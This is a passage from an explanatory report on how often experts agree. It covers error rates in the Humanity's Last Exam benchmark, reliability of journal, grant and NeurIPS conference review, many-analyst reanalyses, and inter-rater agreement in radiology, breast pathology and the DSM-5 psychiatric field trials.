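FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, estimated a much higher figure, with 29% (± 3.7 points) of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions having answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

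In response, Phan and colleagues had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They report that the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. In some cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that settled the question.

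The rule for flagging questions does matter. *ChemExplain* had eight chemists answer each question, and flagging every question that at least one of them missed would flag 92% of the questions. Flagging only those that fewer than five chemists answered correctly would flag 6%. The remaining gap, between 25% and 29%, is also less meaningful than it looks, because FutureHouse's margin of error seems too narrow. To get a margin of 3.7 points from a random sample, reviewers would have to check more than half of HLE's questions in those subjects.

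Phan and colleagues also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer who looks for the best possible answer may reject a sound question. They add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and do not appear in any paper.

The second argument is weaker. It explains why a reviewer might find no support for an answer, but FutureHouse reported answers that published evidence contradicts. It also fits poorly with the claim that the answers are easy to verify, because another expert can't confirm a result that only the contributor has seen.

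The organisers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version of the question set that they can keep correcting.

### Checking the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts weighed the results. In the second, two groups of specialists independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the team's experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

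The results were:

- 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged
- 1,143 (46%) passed after repairs
- 689 (28%) remained uncertain

The three-quarters figure overstates how much of HLE is wrong, because some of the repaired questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The change in models' scores after the repairs gives a better estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set of text-only questions and 38.04 points, from 14% to 52%, on the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. If its results on all the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95 / 38.04 = 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

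That 26% includes some repairs to notation as well as wrong answers. The large gains suggest that many of the original answers were wrong, but part of the gain may come from the method, because the team used the models' attempts to help decide which questions to examine. The team was therefore more likely to find errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

The problems differed by subject. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, and left about 3% undecided. The answers that the team repaired in these subjects were nearly always incorrect, rather than vague or incomplete. Among the chemistry questions that did not pass, 67.3% of the answers were valid. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that made its own conditions impossible to meet.

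In physics, reviewers found fewer than 30% of those answers valid and marked most of the others "uncertain". Physicists may disagree about these answers, but the team also used that label when it lacked the right specialist.

Yeadon and colleagues' review of 99 physics questions from HLE supports the second explanation. The questions were all text-only and needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers concluded that 16 of the reference answers (16%, 95% confidence interval about 10% to 25%) were incorrect or physically impossible. They could usually work out the correct answer, and of the 90 questions set aside for their main study, they corrected the answers to 14 and kept them. The corrections mattered because AI monitors missed far more errors when the researchers certified a wrong answer as correct.

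The team dropped another 11 of the 90 because the questions themselves were faulty. Some contradicted themselves, and three described imaginary laws of physics too loosely to give a single answer. In total, 25 of the 90 (28%) had a wrong answer or a fault the team could not repair. This is close to FutureHouse's 29% and the 26% implied by the *HLE-Verified* scores, and well above the organisers' 15.4%. The three similar estimates cover different questions and count different faults, so the match may be partly luck.

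Competent physicists could reasonably give different answers to only some of those 25 questions. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would have been marked wrong.

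## How often do researchers agree when they judge research or analyse data?

Reviewers of new papers and grant proposals have no equivalent of an exam question's reference answer, which is itself sometimes wrong. They have to decide whether the work is sound, original and important, and they agree about that far less often than Yeadon and colleagues' annotators agreed about whether a final answer was right.

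### Journal reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how much reviewers agreed about the same submission, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. If reviewers recommend accepting half of submissions, that corresponds to about 59% agreement, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the studies reported an ICC or a correlation instead of kappa. Their average reliability was 0.34, or 0.23 when larger studies get more weight. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because small studies tended to report more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with low figures often went unpublished.

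Bornmann and colleagues found no difference in agreement between disciplines. Only seven of the 44 figures they compared came from the natural sciences, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between the natural and social sciences. They also cite the sociologist Stephen Cole's argument that no field has much consensus at its research frontier. This would explain why physicists who agree about established physics can still disagree about a new manuscript.

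### Grant reviewers

The largest recent study of grant review, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar figures in 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and a typical score was 0.57 points away from the average for its application. The applications also differed little from one another, so the ICC for a single review was only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application usually received raised the ICC to 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

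Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications, and differences in their general strictness explained little of this disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores to remove those differences, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

In a better-known and more extreme result, Pier and colleagues (2018) had more than 40 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement about their quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee replied in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that all of those applications had eventually won funding. They then looked at 72 biomedical applications covering the full range of quality, each with three reviewers. Across the full set, the reliability of a single review was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the best-scoring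 applications, it was much lower and sometimes exactly zero.

So the NIH reviewers may still be able to tell strong applications from weak ones, even if they can't rank the strong ones. That is still a serious problem for funders, who have to choose among strong applications when they can pay for only one in ten. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that, under a hypothetical cut-off score for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

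Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but only with the people they talked to. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four mock NIH panels that assessed overlapping sets of applications. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 for initial scores. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them, so one panel's near-consensus did not predict what another would decide. The applications were all strong, and agreement between panels would probably have been higher for an ordinary mix. Even so, the gap is a clear warning that when experts adjudicate by discussion, another group may not reach the same answer.

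A few studies report much more agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers of proposals to a European Union research programme agreed closely before and after they met, and links this partly to the high quality of the proposals. Uniformly high scores can produce close agreement by themselves, as with the chemists' ratings of question quality. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the least varied scores. Its reviewers stayed closest to the average for each application, at 0.54 points, but its ICC was the lowest.

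The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of disciplines by reviewer agreement. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) used an ICC to study 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found that ratings were more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. Hesselberg and colleagues measured distance from the average score and found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences. The gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement, and nearly all the evidence for it came from one funder.

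### Two committees for the same paper

Whether a paper is accepted usually depends on a committee's decision rather than on one reviewer's score. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers, each time using about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees in 2021 did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

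| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement because they count as agreed rejections 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of decisions and kappa was 0.31.

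Committees reject most submissions, so much of their agreement is about rejections. In both years, each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. A committee choosing at random would have accepted about a quarter of them. Agreement was even lower on the most highly rated papers. In 2021, 51 papers were chosen by at least one committee for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two highest categories. Both committees chose only three of these, and 26 were rejected by the other committee.

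Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the inconsistency. They treated each 2014 score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as reviewers in general see it, the reviewer's usual leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so once leniency is removed, about half the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

Even this may overstate how much reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence note that the correlation they observed between committees, 0.55, is close to the 0.50 their model implies, but 0.50 is the model's prediction for two single reviewers. Each committee's score was an average of at least three reviewers' scores. Averaging three should cancel out much of the individual opinion and give a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between committees implies one of about 0.29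 between two single reviewers, which matches the upper end of the Norwegian range. The observed correlation may be lower than expected because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, as the NIH panellists did.

The model also predicted that the second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. Cortes and Lawrence thought the small sample could explain why the actual figure in 2014 was lower, but the much larger 2021 experiment produced almost the same figure as in 2014.

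Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the 203 papers with split decisions and got responses on 99. In 48% of the responses, the committee member called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some splits happened because one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

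### Are reviewers supposed to disagree?

Some researchers think low agreement is a sign of good reviewing. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who argued that too much agreement means some reviewers are redundant. They also cite Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel whose members disagree may be highly competent because it represents a wide range of views. Editors may deliberately pair a specialist with a generalist, and Pier (2017) describes NIH panels as built on "distributed expertise". On this view, reviewers' scores should sometimes differ because one reviewer judges the statistics and another judges the biology.

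Reviewers who all know a topic well mostly don't agree more than other reviewers, which suggests that differences in expertise don't cause most of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked specialists would disagree less than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. They suggest that specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, although funders may also send them the hardest applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers with more expertise were no more likely to agree on what to fund.

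An Australian trial found higher agreement. Bornmann and colleagues describe a system in which a few highly expert readers each assessed every proposal in their own subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the research teams had a reliability of 0.88. This works out at about 0.63 for a single reader, more than twice the Norwegian figures. But these readers had more expertise than ordinary reviewers and had all read the same set of proposals. The second difference may matter more, since a reviewer who sees only a few proposals has little to compare them with.

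Comparing whole panels is a better test of the argument. If individual reviewers disagree because they notice different things, two panels that each combine what their members notice should usually reach the same decision. The NeurIPS committees and the NIH panels did not. The argument does fit the NeurIPS papers in which only one committee spotted a serious flaw, because those reviewers had different information. In such cases, checking the alleged flaw makes more sense than averaging the scores.

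Disagreement can also reflect real uncertainty about the work. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 reviewers rated a strong proposal, and 55% of them gave it the same overall score. Each also rated a version with a riskier research plan, a riskier investigator or both, and the share giving the most common score fell to between 29% and 39%. Reasonable people differ about how much risk is worth taking, and a funder may want to know about that disagreement. But Hesselberg and colleagues argue that only so much disagreement is acceptable, even when there are good reasons for it. If a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the decision depends more on the choice of reviewers than on the application.

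Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citation counts seven years later. The correlation was not significant among accepted papers (0.05) and weak among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of a paper's value, but these results suggest that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers can disagree even when they analyse the same data to answer the same specific question, although data analysis looks more objective than reviewing. In the best-known test, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned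 players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and the estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that teams' expertise did not explain the variation in studies like this one.

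The organisers of such projects may have picked questions that were unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, dealt with this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies and taking one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim, making 504 reanalyses in all. The results were:

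- 74% supported the original conclusion
- 24% found no effect or were inconclusive
- 2% found an effect in the opposite direction

Analysts rarely disagreed about the direction of an effect, but they often disagreed about whether the data showed one. All the analysts upheld the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority upheld it for 80.

Estimates of effect size varied more. Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The median new estimate was 0.35, compared with 0.43 for the originals.

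These totals allow a rough estimate of how often two analysts agreed. If every claim had the same 74% chance of being upheld in each reanalysis, all five analysts would have upheld about 22 claims out of 100. They actually upheld 34, so some claims were more likely to be upheld than others. A standard model that lets the chance vary between claims (the beta-binomial) can match both the 34 claims upheld by all five analysts and the 80 upheld by a majority. In that model, two analysts agree on whether the original conclusion holds for about 68% of claims, compared with 61% by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.18, almost the same as for journal reviewers. Kappa would probably be higher for a broader set of claims, since these were all published positive findings and the project had dropped papers whose results it tried and failed to reproduce.

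Poor analysis does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no closer to the original results, though few rated themselves as beginners. Reanalyses that other experts rated as high quality agreed with the original conclusions no more often than those rated as medium quality. The type of study mattered more. Results from experiments were 15 to 20 percentage points more robust than results from observational data. Aczel and colleagues suggest that an experiment leaves the analyst fewer choices, such as which variables to control for. The true spread could be wider than they found, because the analysts could read the original paper and may have followed its approach.

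Studies with human analysts take a lot of labour. A project with 164 finance teams took about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which used AI agents to reanalyse ten published papers instead. Some papers' conclusions held up much better than others', and every analysis that overturned a conclusion passed an independent validity check. The AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also often reached opposite conclusions about whether the same data supported a hypothesis.

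When many analysts do agree, the evidence can look stronger than it is. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) explains that their estimates are not independent, because they all come from one dataset. If the original researchers happened to survey an unusual group of people, 73 teams could all reach the same wrong result.

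## How often do radiologists and pathologists agree?

Radiologists read scans, and pathologists examine tissue under a microscope. Unlike grant reviewers, who may never learn whether a score was right, they sometimes learn whether their judgment was correct, because a biopsy or the patient's later health can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer. Researchers can therefore check how often these experts are right as well as how often they agree.

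Researchers measure agreement among radiologists and pathologists with reader studies. They collect scans or slides from past patients, remove names and diagnoses, and give the same set to several doctors. Each doctor records a diagnosis without seeing anyone else's. The doctors often read the set again weeks or months later, which shows how consistent each one is. Some studies also have a reference diagnosis, which may come from a biopsy, years of follow-up, or a panel of senior doctors who looked at the same images.

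### Agreement on scans and photographs

An MRI scan can show that a vertebra has collapsed, but doctors must judge whether cancer or osteoporosis caused it. In *Agreement on MRI Diagnosis in Compressive Malignant Vertebral Fractures*, dos Santos, Herrero and colleagues (2023) measured how well six readers agreed on scans of 63 patients. The readers were two radiology residents, a radiologist on a fellowship, a more senior radiologist and two spine surgeons. They classified each lumbar vertebra as intact, fractured with benign features or fractured by cancer. Kappa for each pair of readers was between 0.62 and 0.77, and surgeons agreed with radiologists about as well as radiologists agreed with one another.

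Experts agreed much less in a study of the cervix that had the same design, though it wasn't radiology. In poorer countries, health workers often screen for cervical cancer by applying dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looking for changes. They need to see the whole transformation zone, where most cervical cancers begin. If part of it is hidden inside the cervical canal, they can't treat the woman on the same visit and have to refer her elsewhere.

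Benkortbi, Catarino and colleagues (2023), in *Inter- and intra-observer agreement in the assessment of the cervical transformation zone*, asked five experts to sort 100 photographs by whether the zone was entirely on the outer surface of the cervix, partly inside the canal but fully visible, or not fully visible. Kappa was 0.31. Given how often the experts chose each type, that means two of them agreed on about 55% of photographs, compared with 34% by chance. All five agreed on only 19 of the 100 photographs.

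These differences would matter to the women, because a "not fully visible" classification leads to a referral. One expert put 14 photographs in that group and another put 36. When the experts classified the same photographs again two to three months later, the average count hardly changed, but one expert's count fell from 36 to 21 and another's rose from 26 to 37.

The two studies don't show that MRI readers are more skilled than cervix experts, because their tasks differed. The MRI readers also classified intact vertebrae, which are probably easier to agree on. The cervix experts had only photographs, whereas in a clinic they could have moved the cervix to see further into the canal.

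A single reader can also greatly reduce a group's agreement. In *How consistent is the interpretation of renal scarring in pediatric patients* (Naznine, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), four specialists looked for scars on kidney scans of 220 children. All had at least ten years' experience and had met briefly beforehand to align their criteria. Three of them agreed fairly well on whether a kidney was scarred, with pairwise kappas between 0.49 and 0.82. The fourth agreed with the others barely more than chance, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.22.

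That reader seems to have applied a different standard fairly consistently. On a second reading three to four weeks later, the reader's kappa with their own earlier answers was 0.70 for left kidneys and 0.74 for right ones. Without that reader, the study would have reported good agreement.

### How weak study designs affect the figures

Many studies have so few readers that one unusual doctor can decide the result. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 reader studies from a single year. The median study had four readers and 47 patients, and 21 of the studies had only two readers. Only 12 of the 79 justified their sample size.

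Estimates of kappa from small samples are imprecise. If two readers agree on 80% of 47 patients, and each finds the disease in half of the patients, kappa is 0.60 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.83. That interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Some studies are smaller still. In *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* (Tweel, Ecclestone and colleagues, 2023), seven pathologists diagnosed seven biopsies twice, once from ordinary stained slides and once from images made with a new laser microscope. Four pathologists gave the same diagnosis both times for every biopsy, so their kappa was 1. One changed a single diagnosis and got 0.61, and another changed two and got 0.36. Seven biopsies are too few to support the paper's claim that the two methods are diagnostically equivalent.

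Other design choices raise agreement. In 85% of the studies that Quinn and colleagues reviewed, every reader interpreted the same stored image. In practice, a second doctor might order a new scan, and differences in how staff take scans would add to disagreement. Researchers also tend to leave out poor images. Benkortbi and colleagues excluded blurred photographs, and Naznine and colleagues picked their 220 children from 693 partly for scan quality.

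Choosing only patients known to be ill has a less predictable effect. Seventy percent of the reviewed studies did this, so they can't show how often doctors would agree on whether the disease is present. The patients may also be unusually alike, which tends to lower kappa and the ICC.

Readers can't rely on these studies' conclusions to judge how well the experts agreed. Quinn and colleagues found that studies with favourable conclusions reported kappas anywhere from −0.05 to 1.00. They recommend publishing the full table of who gave which diagnosis, so that others can calculate whatever measure they need.

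### The breast biopsy study

One study that did publish such a table is also among the largest. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested 115 pathologists from eight US states. They drew 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, and sorted them into four diagnoses:

- **benign without atypia** (72 biopsies)
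- **atypia**, an abnormal growth of cells that raises the risk of later cancer (72)
- **ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS)**, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts (73)
- **invasive cancer** (23)

Three internationally known breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses. They first diagnosed all 240 biopsies separately, then settled their disagreements in four day-long meetings. Each participant read 60 of the biopsies, one slide per biopsy, and knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. Participants had unlimited time but couldn't consult a colleague or order further tests. The researchers wanted to see how participants worked in their own practices, so they gave them no shared definitions.

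The participants matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings (95% confidence interval 73.4% to 77.0%). The published counts give a kappa of about 0.66. Agreement varied widely by diagnosis. The first column of figures below shows the share of readings that matched the reference. The other two show the chance that a diagnosis is repeated by another participant, or by the same participant at least nine months later.

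| Diagnosis | Matches reference | Another pathologist repeats it | Same pathologist repeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Weighting the third column by how often participants gave each diagnosis suggests that pairs of participants agreed on about 72% of slides, for a kappa of about 0.61.

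Atypia lies between benign tissue and DCIS in severity. When the panel called a slide atypia, pathologists gave a milder diagnosis in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%. On one such slide, 9 of 27 pathologists diagnosed benign tissue, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS. A woman diagnosed with DCIS might have surgery or radiation, while one with a benign diagnosis might return to routine screening.

Experience helped a little. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw at least 20. The participants could also tell, to some extent, which of their readings were less reliable. They matched the reference in 79% of the readings they felt confident about and 60% of the rest.

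Many pathologists objected that the press and public took the study to show that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses were wrong, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable in a laboratory trade magazine. Their objection has some force, because the researchers deliberately oversampled difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. In a later analysis reported by The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, the researchers adjusted for the ordinary US mix of cases and estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses. It would still downgrade about half of the atypia diagnoses, so the high overall figure offers little reassurance to a woman diagnosed with atypia.

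Other pathology studies also find close agreement on whether cancer is present and weaker agreement on finer distinctions. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), which tested a microscope for use during breast surgery, two pathologists agreed in 97.3% of 146 comparisons on whether a sample contained a tumour (kappa 0.94). *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a 2023 evidence review, cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which pathologists graded DCIS by features such as how abnormal the cells looked. The kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and most were below 0.60.

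Real diagnostic reports also show weak agreement on atypia. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. The two agreed in 90% of cases on whether the most common form of atypia was present. But most specimens had none, so agreement would have been high even by chance, and kappa was only 0.44. The specialist confirmed 31 of the 74 original diagnoses of this atypia and found 20 cases that were not in the original reports. Doctors had sent all the specimens for a second opinion, so the cases were probably harder than average.

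### Do pathologists agree with themselves?

The last column of the breast biopsy table comes from 49 pathologists who read the same 60 slides twice. For atypia, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Across all four diagnoses, weighted as before, they repeated it on about 79% of slides, for a kappa of about 0.70.

Pathologists disagreed with a colleague on about 28% of slides and with their own earlier reading on about 21%. Unlike with the kidney scans, most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from borderline slides rather than from stable differences in standards. Training pathologists to adopt a colleague's standards wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement, though clearer criteria might reduce it.

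Pathologists can agree with their own earlier answers much more often when the question is narrower and they have had the same training. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) covers 751 pathologists who learned to estimate what share of a lung tumour's cells carry PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. The pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days. They gave the same answer 95.9% of the time on whether the share reached 1% (kappa 0.87) and 91.4% of the time on whether it reached 50% (kappa 0.83). They had far less time to forget their first answers than the breast pathologists did, so memory may explain part of the difference.

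Agreement depends on what is being judged, even when the same doctor examines the same tissue twice. In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings* (2026), two pathologists in Uganda each examined 100 breast specimens on glass slides and then on a screen, two weeks apart. The kappas between each pathologist's two readings were 0.91 and 0.86 for the diagnosis, but 0.40 and 0.20 for the grade of the cancer.

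### Is a panel's diagnosis the truth?

Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence their panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. When the three panel members worked separately, they all gave the same diagnosis for 180 of the 240 biopsies. Based on the published counts, any two of them agreed on about 82% to 83% of slides, roughly ten percentage points more than two ordinary participants did.

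The counts also show that the panel did more than take a vote. In at least five and at most ten of the 60 disputed cases, it settled on a diagnosis that no more than one member had given at first. In one of these cases, two members had missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, which the panel confirmed when it met.

Experts can also see the same feature and disagree about what it means. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked 13 breast specialists from the UK and Ireland to judge whether 10 difficult biopsies showed atypia. Some took a loss of the cells' usual orientation as a sign of atypia, while others took it as evidence against it.

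On average, 64% of pairs of specialists agreed before discussing the biopsies. After two meetings, the reported figure was 77%, although the published votes give about 73%. The gain looks larger in the abstract, which compares a kappa of 0.22 before the meetings with a figure of 0.6 afterwards. The second figure appears to be Gwet's AC1, a different measure of agreement, which was 0.33 before the meetings.

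Discussion reversed the majority on two biopsies. On one, 10 of the 13 specialists saw atypia beforehand, but only 3 of the 9 who voted afterwards did, so at least three changed their minds. The reference diagnosis for these two biopsies would therefore have depended on whether the panel voted before or after the meetings.

Later outcomes couldn't show who was right. All ten women had more tissue removed, which was benign, and their next mammograms were normal, but the researchers had chosen only cases with benign outcomes. Atypia is also a sign of future risk, which one normal mammogram doesn't rule out.

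A panel of the same doctors that a study is testing is a weaker standard still. Benkortbi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if at least three of their five experts gave it, and dropped photographs without a majority. The experts' kappas ranged from 0.31 to 0.73 against this standard, compared with 0.10 to 0.53 against one another. They look more accurate partly because each expert's own vote helped to set the standard. Naznine and colleagues used majority votes to mark the scars on their kidney scans, partly to provide training data for AI. With that method, the other readers can outvote the fourth without anyone finding out whether the fourth was wrong.

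Freedman and Machin (1993), in *Pathology review in cancer research*, argue that panels are useful for checking which patients belong in a clinical trial when local pathologists often disagree with the panel but the panel's members agree well with one another. They add that this combination is uncommon. In the breast biopsies, for example, the panel members' first diagnoses matched the final one 97% of the time on invasive cancer, but ordinary pathologists matched it 96% of the time and hardly needed the panel. On atypia, where ordinary pathologists did need help, the panel members' own figure fell to 80%.

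Checking diagnoses against later outcomes can reveal mistakes that measures of agreement miss. In the vertebra study, dos Santos and colleagues confirmed each diagnosis with a biopsy or at least two years of follow-up. The best reader found 75% of the fractures caused by cancer, and one resident found only 36%. Yet that resident gave exactly the same answers on both readings, a self-agreement kappa of 1.00, and had kappas of 0.64 to 0.76 with the other readers.

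The readers made most of their mistakes on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose fractures often look benign on MRI, so a panel of experts could easily agree on the wrong diagnosis for such a patient.

Follow-up has weaknesses as a standard. Doctors in the vertebra study took biopsies when the scan looked suspicious and otherwise waited, so a slow-growing cancer could have passed as benign. Also, once a surgeon has removed a DCIS, nobody can find out whether it would have become invasive. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, distinguishes diagnostic error from overdiagnosis, in which an abnormality meets the criteria for a disease but would never have harmed the patient. A pathologist can therefore apply the criteria correctly and still give a diagnosis that leads to unnecessary treatment.

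CLP quotes an editorial on the Elmore study that describes breast disease as a "biological continuum", but treatment decisions require separate categories. Long-term follow-up could help pathologists decide where to draw the boundaries of atypia by showing how often women on each side of a proposed boundary develop cancer. It could rarely show that an individual woman's atypia diagnosis was wrong, because most women with atypia never develop breast cancer.

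## How often do clinicians agree on psychiatric diagnoses and on the quality of medical advice?

Psychiatrists, unlike pathologists, rarely find out later whether a diagnosis was right. They diagnose most disorders from what patients tell them and how patients behave, so the main check on a diagnosis is whether a second clinician would make the same one. Doctors who judge an AI system's medical advice are in a similar position, because no laboratory test shows whether a reply was cautious enough or included the right questions.

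Psychiatrists have known for decades that they often disagree on diagnoses. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a study from around 1970 that compared hospital admissions in New York and London. Many patients diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness by London standards. In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, the third edition of its diagnostic manual, which gave explicit criteria for each disorder so that clinicians would agree more often.

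### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5) in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how often clinicians using the draft criteria would agree. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres assessed 2,246 patients, over 86% of whom had two interviews with different clinicians. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, so that few patients would recover or fall ill in between.

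The clinicians did not know about any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed patients as usual, then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. They had only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published. The researchers accepted patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often left out. They also recruited extra patients with rarer disorders, then weighted the results to match each clinic's usual mix of patients.

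*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, ranging from about zero to 0.78. The table shows five of them. Its last column gives the chance that when one clinician diagnoses the disorder, the other does too. This is κ + P(1 − κ), where P is the share of the clinic's patients who get the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Kappa at each site | Second clinician also diagnoses it |
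|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 | 77–84% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 | 80–82% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 | 47–80% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 | 30–58% |

Agreement on depression was surprisingly low for such a common diagnosis. At the Houston site, where kappa was 0.25, two clinicians agreed on about 65% of patients, compared with 54% expected by chance. In San Antonio, clinicians agreed on about 73% of patients, but kappa was only 0.13 because fewer patients there had the diagnosis, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

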